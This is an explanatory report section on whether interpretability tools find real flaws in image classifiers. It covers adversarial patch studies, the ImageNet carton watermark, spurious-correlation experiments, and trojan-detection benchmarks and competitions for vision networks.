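People discovered the baseball, the finance neuron and the bird feeder by looking at what units or components respond to. This is slow, and even a large team can cover only a small part of a model. Since 2020, researchers have automated more of it. One program has found thousands of patches that fool an ImageNet classifier at least half the time, without anyone browsing the classifier's features. However, the program uses those features only to narrow its search and doesn't interpret them. Programs that describe features in words have produced far fewer attacks.

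### Units described by logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) automated the labelling of units, a job that Singla and Feizi later paid workers to do. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. They described the units using pictures with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours.

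An earlier method, network dissection, gave each unit the single concept that best matched the places where it was most active. Mu and Andreas allowed combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. They scored a description $L$ of unit $n$ by

$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{|M_n \cap L|}{|M_n \cup L|}$$

where $M_n$ is the set of pixels where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, and $L$ here stands for the pixels that fit the description. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 100 pixels. "Bullring" fits 40 pixels, including 20 of those 100, so its score is 20 ÷ 120, or 0.17. Adding "OR baseball field", which fits another 30 of the 100, raises the score to 50 ÷ 120, or 0.42. The program keeps the ten best descriptions, extends each by one concept, and repeats until the descriptions contain ten concepts.

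The longer descriptions raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low. Even so, they can correct a misleading label. Network dissection labeled one unit a bullring detector, but the longer description showed that it responds to most kinds of sports field. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

A person still had to turn the descriptions into attacks. Mu and Andreas looked at the units with the largest weights for a class and picked descriptions that seemed out of place. One unit that supports "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room". Another unit supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto", and the same edit fooled several other networks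 trained on the same collection of scenes, which suggests a bias in the training data. The igloo did not fool the other networks, so it probably exploits a quirk of this ResNet-18.

These edits show that a written description can be enough to design an attack, but Mu and Andreas report no success rate over a large set of photographs. When they varied the size and position of the pasted pictures, the igloo was quite reliable unless it was too small. An edit meant to make the model label a street as a fire escape was less reliable.

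The fixed list of concepts is another limitation. One unit detects vertical rails, but the list has no such concept, so the program described it as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person can guess what these have in common by looking at the pictures, but software with only the formula would treat them as three unrelated things.

### Units described in sentences

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed the fixed list. They collected 60,000 descriptions that people had written for about 20,000 units, and used them to train a program called MILAN. It takes the 15 images that most activate a unit, marks the regions responsible, and looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

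$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe the marked regions $E$ as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for an arbitrary unit. The second term favours specific descriptions, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls its strength. Suppose people would call the regions "animals" with probability 0.03 and "dog noses" with probability 0.02, but use "animals" for 5% of all units and "dog noses" for only 0.05%. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −2.91 and "dog noses" scores −2.39, so MILAN chooses "dog noses".

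Software can also use written descriptions of units to pick out suspicious ones. Hernandez and colleagues measured how far apart in meaning the words in each description were, and ranked the units by the largest distance between two words. One high-ranking unit in an ImageNet classifier responded to animals and vehicles, and had strong connections to the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers chose three photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted some in by hand.

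In the paper's highlighted example, pasting in a military vehicle changes the network's answer to "amphibian", which the paper treats as an animal class unrelated to the vehicle. But ImageNet's "amphibian" class is for amphibious vehicles, and frogs and newts have their own classes. The network had confused one kind of military vehicle with another, which is a much less surprising mistake. The method for flagging mixed units may still be useful, but this example is poor evidence for it.

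MILAN was more convincing as a way to search a network for a known concern. Hernandez and colleagues examined 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They searched MILAN's descriptions of the networks' units for words such as "face" and "nose" and checked the matches by hand. They found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original pictures. A few seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. Blurring evidently doesn't stop a network from learning to detect faces, though the researchers didn't test whether these units lead to wrong or unfair answers.

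Later programs write better descriptions. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), people picked the new program's descriptions as best more than twice as often as the strongest older method's. But they judged each description against only the ten images that most activated the unit. Such images can be a poor guide to what a unit usually responds to, as they were for CLIP's East Africa unit.

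### Patches that give people ideas

Another approach starts with the desired mistake. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper and colleagues choose an original class and a target class, then optimise a patch as Brown and colleagues did for the toaster sticker. They adjust activations inside BigGAN, an image-generating network, rather than the patch's pixels, and penalise fine, noisy patterns. Because BigGAN has learned to generate realistic objects, the patches tend to contain shapes that people can describe.

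Researchers generated patches to make a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies. Ordinary optimisation produced a patch of fine patterns with no clear objects, while the patches made with BigGAN showed coloured circles. The circles reminded the researchers of a traffic light, so they pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

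In this method, a person looks for objects in the patches and chooses natural pictures that resemble them. The researchers tried at most ten natural pictures for nearly every attack. They tested each attack on 50 photographs of the original class but show only the six for which the model's confidence in the target class rose most. Three of the four attacks they present caused the intended mistake. A later paper by an overlapping team reports that the fourth, meant to make traffic lights look like flies, did not.

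The method also helped with Indian and African elephants, for which visualizations had suggested nothing to paste. The optimised patches contained blue shapes, and adding a blue object to a picture made the network more likely to mistake an Indian elephant for an African one. The researchers suggest that this worked because they optimised the patches on photographs of Indian elephants. A patch made this way shows what is missing from a picture that already contains most of an elephant, rather than what the class looks like in general, as a visualization of "African elephant" does.

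### Searching a quarter of a million pictures

Casper and colleagues automated the rest of the process in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program first makes 30 optimised patches for a pair of classes and keeps the best ten. It runs these and 265,457 natural pictures through the classifier, a ResNet-18, and records the activations in the last layer before the class scores. It then selects as candidates the natural pictures whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of a patch. The comparison gives less weight to units whose activations vary widely between the optimised patches, since those units are less likely to explain why all the patches work.

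The program discards any picture for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely answers. Without this step, the most effective picture for making the classifier answer "fly" would be a picture of a fly. The program then pastes the 300 closest remaining pictures into 50 photographs of the original class at random positions, and keeps the ten pictures that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target.

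Earlier groups had tried a handful of copy/paste attacks each. Casper and colleagues ran 5,000, pairing each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. They also tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, because that mistake could be dangerous in a car's vision system. The last column counts patches that caused the intended mistake on at least half of the photographs, after subtracting mistakes the network already made without a patch.

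| Pairs of classes | Attacks | Patches kept | Patches that worked at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily confused classes | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Clothing and traffic objects | 100 | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

If we count only the best patch for each easily confused pair of classes, 963 of the 5,000 attacks (about 19%) worked at least half the time. This rate is somewhat inflated because the program chose the patches using the same 50 photographs it tested them on. The researchers also tested patches cut from the middle of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those succeeded. Patches showing something else, which the classifier doesn't associate with the target, worked about two thirds as often.

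The results for clothing are much weaker. About half the patches fooled the network on at least one photograph, but only one worked reliably. Like the atlas patches, the method mostly exploits pairs of classes that the network already tends to confuse.

The successful patches exploit both kinds of mistake found with the atlas. Patches of cats made the model mistake envelopes for cartons, presumably because many training photographs of cartons include cats, just as photographs of woks include noodles. Patches of black and white birds made it mistake other things for killer whales, which is more like confusing stitching with teeth.

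A person still has to work out what the ten winning pictures have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this too, by captioning the pictures with one model and asking ChatGPT to summarise the captions. Across five sets of pictures, the summaries correctly identified cats and children, but left out the colours of the birds and the fact that the cars were red or orange. ChatGPT found no common theme in the pictures with parallel lines. In other cases, even a person could not tell which feature mattered. Some patches also got through a loophole in the filter, such as pictures of African elephants that made the vision model mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants.

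### Inspecting features or searching with them?

Neither of these methods clearly meets the first of the four criteria, which requires someone to have examined a unit or a combination of units. Casper and colleagues optimise patches through BigGAN's internal layers, not the classifier's. The classifier supplies only gradients, as it did for the toaster sticker.

A patch optimised to raise the "fly" score could reasonably be called a feature visualization of "fly", because a class score is also a number computed inside the network. The coloured circles would then be internal evidence that came before the traffic light. But the same reasoning would make the original toaster sticker a product of interpretability, although nobody learned anything from it about how the network works.

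Making the patches may not require access to the classifier under attack. Casper and colleagues optimised some against a group of other networks and tried them on the ResNet-50. Many failed, but a fair number raised the average confidence in the target class above 10%. That threshold is low, but the result suggests that someone could sometimes get useful ideas about a model without access to its internals.

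The automated search uses the classifier's activations only to measure how alike two pictures are, so neither the program nor its user needs to know what any unit responds to. Trying all 265,457 pictures on 50 photographs would mean classifying about 13 million images for every pair of classes. Using the activations reduces this to 15,000, although the program must also optimise patches, which takes most of its time. A tester with enough computing power could find the same pictures by trying them all and looking only at the model's answers.

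### From neurons to words to generated pictures

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, built a system that does interpret neurons and uses the result to attack the model. They studied a CLIP vision transformer, in which a neuron's direct contribution to the final encoding is negligible. Switching a neuron off also reveals little, because other neurons make up for it. They therefore calculated how much each neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers:

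$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}(I)\, a_{h,i}(I)\; P\,W_h\,w_n$$

Here $p_{n,i}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $i$ of picture $I$, and $a_{h,i}$ is the weight the class token gives to that token in head $h$. The last part, which doesn't depend on the picture, takes the direction $w_n$ in which the neuron writes, applies the head's matrix $W_h$, and uses $P$ to convert the result into CLIP's final encoding.

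Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures, and that effect nearly always lies along one direction, $r_n$. CLIP encodes text in the same space as pictures, so a program can approximate $r_n$ as a weighted sum of the encodings of a few words. For one neuron, the words with the largest weights included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the neuron's top pictures showed both cars and boats.

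To attack a pair of classes, the program takes the difference $v$ between the encodings of the wrong class name and the right one. It selects the 100 neurons whose directions line up best with $v$ and gives each word $j$ the score

$$s_j = \sum_n \gamma_{n,j}\,(v \cdot r_n)$$

where $\gamma_{n,j}$ is the weight of the word in the neuron's description. If one neuron has $v \cdot r_n = 0.3$ and gives "elephant" a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.15 to the score for "elephant". A word can score high without being related to either class, because it only has to share neurons with the wrong one.

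A language model then writes picture descriptions that combine the 25 best words with the correct object, and an image generator draws them. The program filters out synonyms of the wrong class. A person removes any pictures that show the wrong object or lack the right one. The table shows how many pictures per 100, on average, made CLIP choose the wrong class when it had only the two classes to choose from.

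| Object and wrong answer | Random neurons | Words chosen without neurons | Neurons ranked by switching them off | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, "automobile" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Dog, "deer" | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, "frog" | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, "truck" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, "automobile" | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The third column is the most useful comparison. For those pictures, the program chose the words whose encodings were most similar to $v$, which anyone who can run CLIP's text encoder could do. Looking at the neurons gave better results for all five pairs. The advantage is large for dogs and deer but doubtful for birds and frogs, because their results varied a lot between the three repetitions.

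This is the clearest case of software finding attack material in internal features without anyone browsing them. The success rates are low, even with only two possible answers, but an attacker could generate many pictures and keep the ones that work. Because the pictures are synthetic, the results don't show that placing the same objects together in front of a camera would fool CLIP.

### Agents that run the experiments

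All these programs follow a fixed procedure, but MAIA, the agent introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), plans its own experiments. It uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, with tools to look up the 15 images that most activate a unit, generate or edit pictures, and measure the unit's response. For example, it can find that a unit responds to bow ties, generate one picture of a dog wearing a bow tie and another of a child wearing one, and revise its description of the unit if only one picture activates it.

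Rott Shaham and colleagues used an agent called MAIA to describe 100 units in each of three models. They tested the descriptions by generating new pictures that should or should not activate the units. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's and often as well as those of human experts with the same tools. MAIA also judged which units were trustworthy in a network trained to associate dog breeds with particular backgrounds, and keeping only those units made the network more accurate.

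In the task closest to finding vulnerabilities, however, MAIA didn't use internal features. The researchers gave it access to only one output of an ImageNet classifier, the score for a given class, and asked it to find situations in which that score was unusually low. MAIA identified broad weaknesses but produced no attacks. The researchers also warn that it needs supervision because it tends to seek evidence that confirms its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few images.

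The agent was also hard to reproduce with other models. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) re-ran MAIA with GPT-4o, the agent failed to describe about 30 units on the first attempt. The paper also tried three open models, which often couldn't write working code. OpenMAIA, a version built for open models, followed later that year. *LINE* (2026) also uses a language model to refine its descriptions of units over several rounds.

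*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extends MAIA's search for weaknesses with an agent called SAIA, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has access only to the tested model's output scores. To test a theory, such as that a model recognises teddy bears by educational settings, SAIA generates one set of pictures that should score high and another that should score low. If the scores don't separate the two sets well enough, it studies the exceptions and tries again, up to ten times. In the teddy bear example, it found that the high scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, whether or not they were in a classroom.

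SAIA reported that CLIP matches pictures with "scientist" more strongly when they show a traditional laboratory, and with "teacher" when they show a classroom. It also found that YOLOv8, an object detector, gives pedestrians higher scores when there is a crosswalk. Li and colleagues describe these dependencies as previously unreported. The crosswalk finding could matter for self-driving cars, but the published examples show rescaled scores for generated pictures, so they don't show how often the detector would miss someone crossing elsewhere.

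A tester might well have guessed all three cues, since they are the usual surroundings of the people concerned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's knowledge limits the theories SAIA considers. In tests on models with known dependencies, SAIA did worse when the dependency went against common associations, as with an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. SAIA can look at the highest-scoring pictures in a dataset, which may suggest something less obvious, but those pictures are unlikely to include unusual combinations such as a baseball next to a whale.

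## Does looking inside find flaws that outside testing would miss?

SAIA found an object detector's reliance on crosswalks without inspecting any internal units. Other researchers have found some of the best-known weaknesses of image classifiers in the same way, using only pictures and the model's answers. A flaw discovered from internal features therefore shows the value of interpretability only if outside testing would have missed it or needed far more work to find it. The best evidence on this comes from a watermark that several groups studied by different methods, and from experiments in which researchers hid a flaw in a model and checked who could find it.

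### Texture, backgrounds and groups of mistakes

People mostly recognise things by their shape, but classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When a ResNet-50 named one of the two things, it chose the one matching the shape 22% of the time, while people did so 96% of the time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 classified 76% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 7% of copies that kept the shapes and replaced the textures.

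Backgrounds matter too, though less. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 was 5.2 percentage points less accurate on this test when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class. More training data doesn't always help. A vision transformer with features learned from 3.6 billion images lost 10.4 points, about twice as much as the same design trained only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole network, instead of only its last layer, reduced the drop to 4.4 points.

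In both cases, somebody suspected a cue and then built pictures to test it. Error-grouping methods try to find flaws without anyone having to suspect a cue first. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, encodes a classifier's test pictures with a model like CLIP, then looks for groups of similar pictures on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. Since the encodings of pictures and text are comparable, Domino can also suggest a phrase to describe each group. In 1,235 test settings where the researchers already knew which group the classifier handled badly, Domino found the right group 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

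Domino can only group mistakes on pictures that somebody has collected. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles et al., 2022) avoids this limit by using an image generator. The method generates many pictures of a class, groups the ones the classifier gets wrong, and captions each group. It then generates new pictures from the captions and checks whether the classifier fails on them more often than usual. This check is important because any large set of mistakes will contain some groups that look meaningful by chance.

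*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use generative models to change a suspected cue, such as by replacing a background or removing a watermark, and use language models or vision-language models to filter out bad results. Such a search can still only cover edits that the generative model is prompted to make and is able to draw.

### The watermark on cardboard boxes

ImageNet has a class called "carton", for cardboard boxes. Many of the class's training photographs have a line of Chinese text across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a person to contact there. None of its 50 validation photographs has this text. Networks trained on ImageNet learned to treat the text as evidence of a carton, and three groups have written about this flaw.

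Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, reported it first. They extended the heatmap-sorting software that had earlier revealed the padding around aeroplanes, and applied it to VGG-16. ImageNet has too many classes for people to check every group of heatmaps, so the researchers ranked the classes by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

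where $\mathbb{K}$ is a set of different ways of grouping the heatmaps. $R(C)$ measures how well the groups in $C$ separate. It is high when the heatmaps within each group are similar and the groups are far apart, which suggests that the network recognises some pictures of the class in a different way from the rest.

To test the ranking, they checked 103 classes by hand for suspicious features. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, $\tau$ was a good guide to which ones had such a feature. Among the 20 lowest and 63 random classes, it was little better than guessing. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a class with a low score may still have a suspicious feature. For "carton", one group of heatmaps highlighted the Chinese text in the centre and another a mark in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding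 Relevant Subspaces* (2022) points out that the usual preprocessing crops out the corner mark before the network receives the image, so that mark is probably harmless.

The software also picked out mannequins' heads as evidence for "stole", a kind of shawl. For "swimming trunks", Anders and colleagues found a better clue by sorting the relevance of activations in a middle layer instead of pixels. One of the most distinct groups consisted of photographs of men's bare upper bodies. Sorting activations comes closer to inspecting internal features, but the carton watermark showed up in pixel heatmaps, which makes it a borderline case like the horse and the copyright tag.

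Li and colleagues present the carton watermark as a new finding but don't say how they first noticed it. Their evidence is training photographs, ResNet-50 heatmaps that highlight the text, and a test of the model's answers. They don't report inspecting any units. The heatmaps alone may not have been conclusive, because the text lies across the boxes and a highlighted watermark looks much like a highlighted box.

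The test is more conclusive. The researchers put a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, on every ImageNet validation photograph. The first column of changes below covers all classes, and the second covers only carton photographs, where the watermark should help if the model treats it as evidence of a carton.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons only |
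|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on altered textures | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI), zero-shot | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| Average of 19 models | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The second column is strong evidence that the models use the text, because a mark that only hid part of the picture would not make cartons easier to recognise. The text's appearance matters more than its exact words. Korean text lowered the ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 12.3 points, and the English word "shortcut" lowered it by 6.4. The second row shows that repairing one flaw can worsen another. Training on altered textures made the network rely less on texture but more on the watermark, probably because the alteration preserves the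 shape of the writing.

"Carton" accounts for only part of the damage. The average probability that the ordinary ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 points, much less than the 26.7 points of accuracy it lost. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, offer a likely explanation. They already knew about cartons, credited both earlier groups, and looked for other classes with the same problem. They took 998 ImageNet photographs, made copies with random strings of seven Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or digits, and ran everything through 20 networks. For each class score, and for each unit in the layer before the scores, they calculated

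$$d = \max(A,\ 1-A)$$

where $A$ is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked picture gives a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. A unit that the watermark switches on might have an $A$ of 0.9, and one that it switches off might have an $A$ of 0.1. Both have a $d$ of 0.9.

The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded strongly to Chinese text. In GoogLeNet (called InceptionV1 earlier in this report), up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to it. Latin letters, Hindi and digits mainly raised the scores of classes that naturally include writing, such as "web site" and "book jacket". These results measure changes in the scores, not how often those changes alter the predicted label.

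Of the three groups, only Bykov and colleagues report examining individual units, and even they didn't need the units to find the new classes. Their test used the class scores, which are the model's output, so anyone who can see those scores could run it from outside. They did use the units for a repair, removing the 0.5% of DenseNet-161's last-layer units that responded most to Chinese text and training a classifier for other kinds of objects on the rest. The new classifier relied much less on the text. Removing as many as 10% of the units had no significant effect on its accuracy.

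Heatmaps revealed the carton watermark first, but a patient person could have found it by looking through the training photographs. Grouping the model's errors on the validation photographs would not have revealed it, because no carton there has the watermark. However, the ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, well below its average of 76%. That was a good reason to check the training photographs, where the watermark's text is easy to see.

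### Flaws that nobody has warned you about

Researchers test methods on flaws they have planted, because nobody knows how many natural flaws a model has or whether an explanation of one is right. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on one of three spurious features: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, the researchers put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty.

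They confirmed that each model had learned the flaw with a spurious score,

$$\mathrm{SC} = \Pr\big[f(x \text{ with the feature}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the label that the model gives picture $x$ and $j$ is the class linked to the feature. A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag changes the answer to $j$ for 90 of every 100 pictures that the model had put in another class. The researchers counted a model as flawed above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1.

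The researchers first compared heatmaps by computer, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. When pictures contained the tag, the heatmaps of flawed models usually highlighted it, but those of sound models often did too. For dog breeds, the sound models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag, although these models didn't use the tag. A heatmap that highlights a hospital label is therefore weak evidence that the label affects the diagnosis.

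The flaw is harder to find when a user doesn't suspect the tag and has only pictures without it. On such pictures, heatmaps from flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a user couldn't detect the flaw from the heatmaps. But by their own scale, a value below 0.4 means only weak similarity, so the heatmaps of flawed and sound models did differ. However, a user normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

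The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious feature. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
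|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Effects of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led people to clearly reject the flawed model. Heatmaps and concepts did lower its median rating from 4 to 3, while the sound model's stayed at 4. The concept method, which measures how the model's answer changes along a direction in its activations, did best once people had been told about the problem. But it requires someone to name the concept beforehand, and a user who doesn't suspect a flaw can't know which concept to name.

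The study didn't test methods designed to reveal unexpected features, such as atlases, feature visualization or labelled components, so its results are weak evidence about them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the study's conclusion even for the methods it did test. It proposes a different way of comparing explanations from flawed and sound models, and argues that some methods may detect unknown spurious features.

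### Looking for trojans

A trojan is a flaw planted during training so that a particular trigger produces a chosen wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test methods that generate or select pictures to show what a network responds to. They trained 12 trojans into a ResNet-50, altering or relabelling between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 of its training pictures for each trojan. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 points.

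| Trigger | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | A smiley emoji turns any picture into a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| The style of the whole picture | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82% to 100% |
| An object in the photograph | A fork turns any picture into a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Nine methods each produced ten pictures for every trojan. The researchers showed each method's pictures to a separate group of 100 people, and showed another 100 people the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time. People who saw pictures from all nine did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people recognise the triggers that changed a picture's style.

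Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the last layer before the class scores, chose the ten that raised the target class's score most, and generated a feature visualization of each. These pictures helped people less than visualizations of the target class's own score did. The researchers suggest that a trigger usually involves a pattern across many units, and that visualizing several units produces distracting features unrelated to the trigger.

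The most successful methods included two that optimize patches with an image generator and the copy/paste search program described earlier. None of these requires the user to understand a unit. One way of generating pictures to visualize the target class's score also did well. In a separate test, heatmaps mostly struggled to beat a simple program that marks edges, even when the trigger was in view.

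The experiment had no group that tested the network only from outside. Such a group might have found some of the triggers quickly. If the network labels about 31% of photographs with forks "cicada", anyone who runs a large photo collection through it and looks at the images labelled "cicada" will see many with forks in them. The patches would be much harder to find this way, because few ordinary photographs contain a green star or a clownfish in the right form.

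### The 2024 competition

The network also contained four secret trojans, which the researchers invited others to find (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Each trigger was an everyday object that worked on 18% to 40% of pictures. Entrants knew which wrong label each trigger caused and could use any method, but they had no list of eight options to choose from. Two of the five entries named all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two others named three, and the copy/paste search program named only the spoon.

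One of the winning methods, TextCAVs, does use the network's internal representations. Angus Nicolson, who developed it, trained a linear map from CLIP's text encodings to the network's activations, which gives any word a direction in those activations. A language model supplied words to try, and the method scored each one by how its direction affected the target class, much as Janizek and colleagues later did in their audit of skin-lesion models.

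The words with the largest effect mostly describe normal features of the class, so Nicolson ranked words by how much more the altered network responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet network did. The other winning method, an improved patch generator, also compared the altered network with a clean one. This comparison helps a great deal in finding a planted flaw, but much less in finding a natural one. Comparing a ResNet-50 with another ImageNet network would do little to reveal the carton watermark flaw, since nearly all ImageNet networks have it.

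The patch generator also set a new record in the competition's other task, which repeated the multiple-choice test. Casper and colleagues note that, between the original benchmark and the competition, methods had helped people find all the patch and object triggers. The methods still had not helped people find the triggers based on style.

### Are planted flaws too easy?

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real flaws, because training tends to link the trigger unusually strongly to the wrong answer. An earlier experiment by Anders and colleagues supports this. They added the same small grey square to the training pictures of two networks. For one network, they added it to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures and left the labels unchanged, to mimic a natural watermark. For the other, they made it a trojan by adding it to a tenth of all the pictures and labelling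 those pictures "airplane".

They then tried to pick out the altered pictures from the networks' activations, giving each picture labelled "airplane" the score

$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \hat{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the list of activations for picture $x_i$, $\hat{a}$ is the average list for the class, and $v$ is the direction in which the pictures' activations vary most. A high score marks a picture as unusual. For the trojan, this separated altered pictures from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. For the square that appeared only on real aeroplanes, the AUC was barely above 0.5, no better than guessing.

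A frog with a grey square and the label "airplane" stands out because it has nothing else in common with aeroplanes. An aeroplane with a grey square still looks like an aeroplane to the network. Most of the flaws in ImageNet classifiers resemble this second case, since noodles appear in real woks and feeders appear next to real hummingbirds. Success with trojans is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the same methods would work on flaws that nobody planted.

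Later tests have not closed this gap. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 competition to identify hidden triggers, but the models predicted time series instead of classifying pictures. It also lists earlier contests on image classifiers, including a series of 27 tasks that the US standards agency NIST ran from 2020 to 2024 on detecting trojans and reducing their effects. *SwordBench* (2026) adapts the watermark test to ten ImageNet classes, with 11,700 training pictures, and deliberately makes the models more sensitive to a watermark for each class. It measures how well researchers can steer a model's internal representations, so it tests repair rather than discovery.

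### What critics and defenders say

Casper and colleagues write that there are "comparatively few cases where these tools have identified previously unknown bugs in models". They blame this partly on a dependence on datasets. A method that explains a model's response to existing pictures can reveal only features in those pictures, and someone who has the pictures could check the model's answers directly. Stephen Casper, the paper's lead author, develops the criticism in his 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, where he judges interpretability by its usefulness for practical tasks such as finding bugs. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also from 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues more broadly against the ways such research is supposed to make AI safer.

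The benchmark is the critics' strongest experimental example. The researchers knew that the network had a flaw and which wrong label it caused, two things a real auditor would not know. Even so, pictures of the most relevant units helped people less than a picture of the class as a whole. Defenders can reply that single units were the wrong place to look. TextCAVs worked with directions across many units and named all four secret triggers, just as combinations of units had revealed the hummingbird feeder when single units did not. But TextCAVs had a clean network for comparison, so this reply is only partly convincing.

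Defenders of inspecting internal features mainly argue that it suggests tests nobody would otherwise have tried. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives several examples of flaws found through explanations, including classifiers that recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails, and one that had not learned to separate a dumbbell from the arm lifting it. The boat and train examples are not very persuasive, because a tester could easily have thought of water and rails. The dumbbell example is stronger, since people rarely think of an arm as part of the background.

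Casper and colleagues also defend interpretability in their report on the competition, arguing that it can sometimes predict how a network will behave on new kinds of pictures, which a test set can't do. They cite the activation atlas, the igloo in the corridor and several other attacks that combine familiar objects in unfamiliar ways. This doesn't contradict the earlier complaint, because a method's successes can be real but few.

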